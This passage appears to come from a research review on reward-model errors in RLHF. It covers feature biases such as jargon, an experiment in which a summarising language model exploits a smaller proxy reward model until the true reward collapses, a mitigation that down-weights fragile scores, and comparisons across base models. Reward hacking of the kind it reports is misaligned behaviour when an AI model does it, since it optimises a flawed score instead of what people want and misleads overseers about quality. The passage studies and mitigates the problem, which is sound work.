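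Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Labellers' biases explain part of this difference, but the original comparisons contained only a mild preference for some of these features. For example, when only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model trained on few examples of one without the other has little basis for telling them apart when the rewritten answers separate them.

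Two features of the test may exaggerate the problem. It counts even a tiny difference in score as a full preference, so near-ties in the reward model's scores can look like strong disagreement with people. The people who judged the rewritten answers were also not the ones who labelled the training data, and the two groups may have had different standards.

### Training against the errors

Reinforcement learning favours answers that the reward model scores too high, so a language model in training does not encounter the reward model's errors at random. To measure this, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a larger reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then trained a language model on the smaller model's scores. In the main experiment,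 the language model was Pythia 1B, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts.

As training went on, the smaller reward model's scores kept rising while the larger one's collapsed. The smaller model's accuracy on the language model's new answers fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. The experiment shows how training exploits differences between two rewards, but the larger model's reward, which counts as true here, may have inherited biases of its own. That model is built from Llama and is one of the ten that Christian and colleagues examined.

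Ono and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers whose scores are fragile. In each group of answers to a prompt, training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. They calculate how far the reward model's final weights would have to move before the answer crossed the average:

$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{score} - \text{average score}|}{\text{distance of the answer's features from the average features}} .$$

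An answer that leads by 0.2 and has a feature distance of 2 has $\Delta = 0.1$. An answer with the same lead and a distance of 0.5 has $\Delta = 0.4$. The method multiplies each answer's influence on training by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious the method is. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first answer has no influence and the second keeps 75% of its own.

On the summarisation task, the larger model scored the untrained language model's summaries above human-written ones 16% of the time. Standard training raised this to 21%, and the cautious method raised it to 60%. The cautious method was not always the best, and it did not prevent the collapse when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was very small. It also doesn't check whether the alternative weights would still fit the comparisons, so it detects scores that a small change in the weights could reverse,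 even if the labels rule that change out.

The base model matters for this kind of training too. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from two descendants of the same pretrained Llama model, with the same comparisons and settings. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B, and separately to train Tulu 3 8B by reinforcement learning. The last two columns show average scores on other tests, and the set of tests differs between the two uses.

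| Base of the reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

The Llama-based reward model scored higher on the benchmark and was better at choosing among existing answers, but reinforcement learning with it barely improved on the starting score of 54.1. A weaker penalty did not fix this. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score could therefore end up with a worse language model. One possible explanation, which Malik and colleagues did not test, is that reinforcement learning led Tulu to answers that the Llama-based model scored inaccurately.

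### Too little data or the wrong data

Many of the biases above come from too little data, not from a lack of identifiability. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so unlimited comparisons of its answers would eventually include "Love" against "Freedom". With the booking tool, however, if labellers always judge the request before seeing the ticket, no number of judgements will show what each ticket is worth.

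In practice the boundary is less clear, because a comparison that would appear once in a billion pairs is effectively missing. A more useful question is whether a developer should collect more comparisons of the same kind or of a different kind.

The existing results are mixed on whether more comparisons would help. The narrowing gap between Llama and Gemma suggests a shortage that more data can fix. Qwen's persistent gap suggests that something else is wrong, but the runs used at most 106,000 comparisons, so they cannot show how large the gap would eventually be. Ono and colleagues used from 116,000 to 2.3 million pairs. Beyond about a million, the smaller reward model overfitted and the trained language models got worse. All those pairs came from the starting model, so the additional ones gave little information about the answers the language model produced later.

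Targeted data have helped in some cases. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each comparison and added randomly chosen statements of identity to the answers. Training on these copies greatly reduced the effect of such statements on accuracy, and the improvement partly carried over from gender to race. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, which lowered the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was on jargon and vagueness, while disagreement rose slightly on lists and flattery. Both methods add an assumption that the original labellers did not supply. The first assumes that statements of identity should make no difference, and the second assumes that the exaggerated answer should lose.

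A better experiment would start from several base models and train each on 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million comparisons from the same source. Each condition would need several runs to separate chance differences between runs from differences between base models. A second set of runs would replace a few hundred of the comparisons with human judgements of the feature in question, such as choices between answers that differ only in whether they stress independence or friendship.

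If the gap between base models kept shrinking towards zero as ordinary comparisons accumulated, the problem would be a shortage of data. If the gap levelled off but the targeted judgements closed it, the ordinary comparisons would lack the necessary information, at least for practical purposes. If even the targeted judgements left a gap, the cause would probably be the reward model's design or training. Christian and colleagues, for instance, trained only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might have moved their models further from where they started.

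The experimenter should also keep some of the human judgements out of training and test the reward models on them. The Reddit experiment suggests that reward models from different bases can come to agree with one another and still disagree with people, so closing the gap between them would not by itself show that the reward was right. Finally, the experimenter should train a language model on each reward and have people judge its new answers, because errors in the reward do the most harm on those answers.
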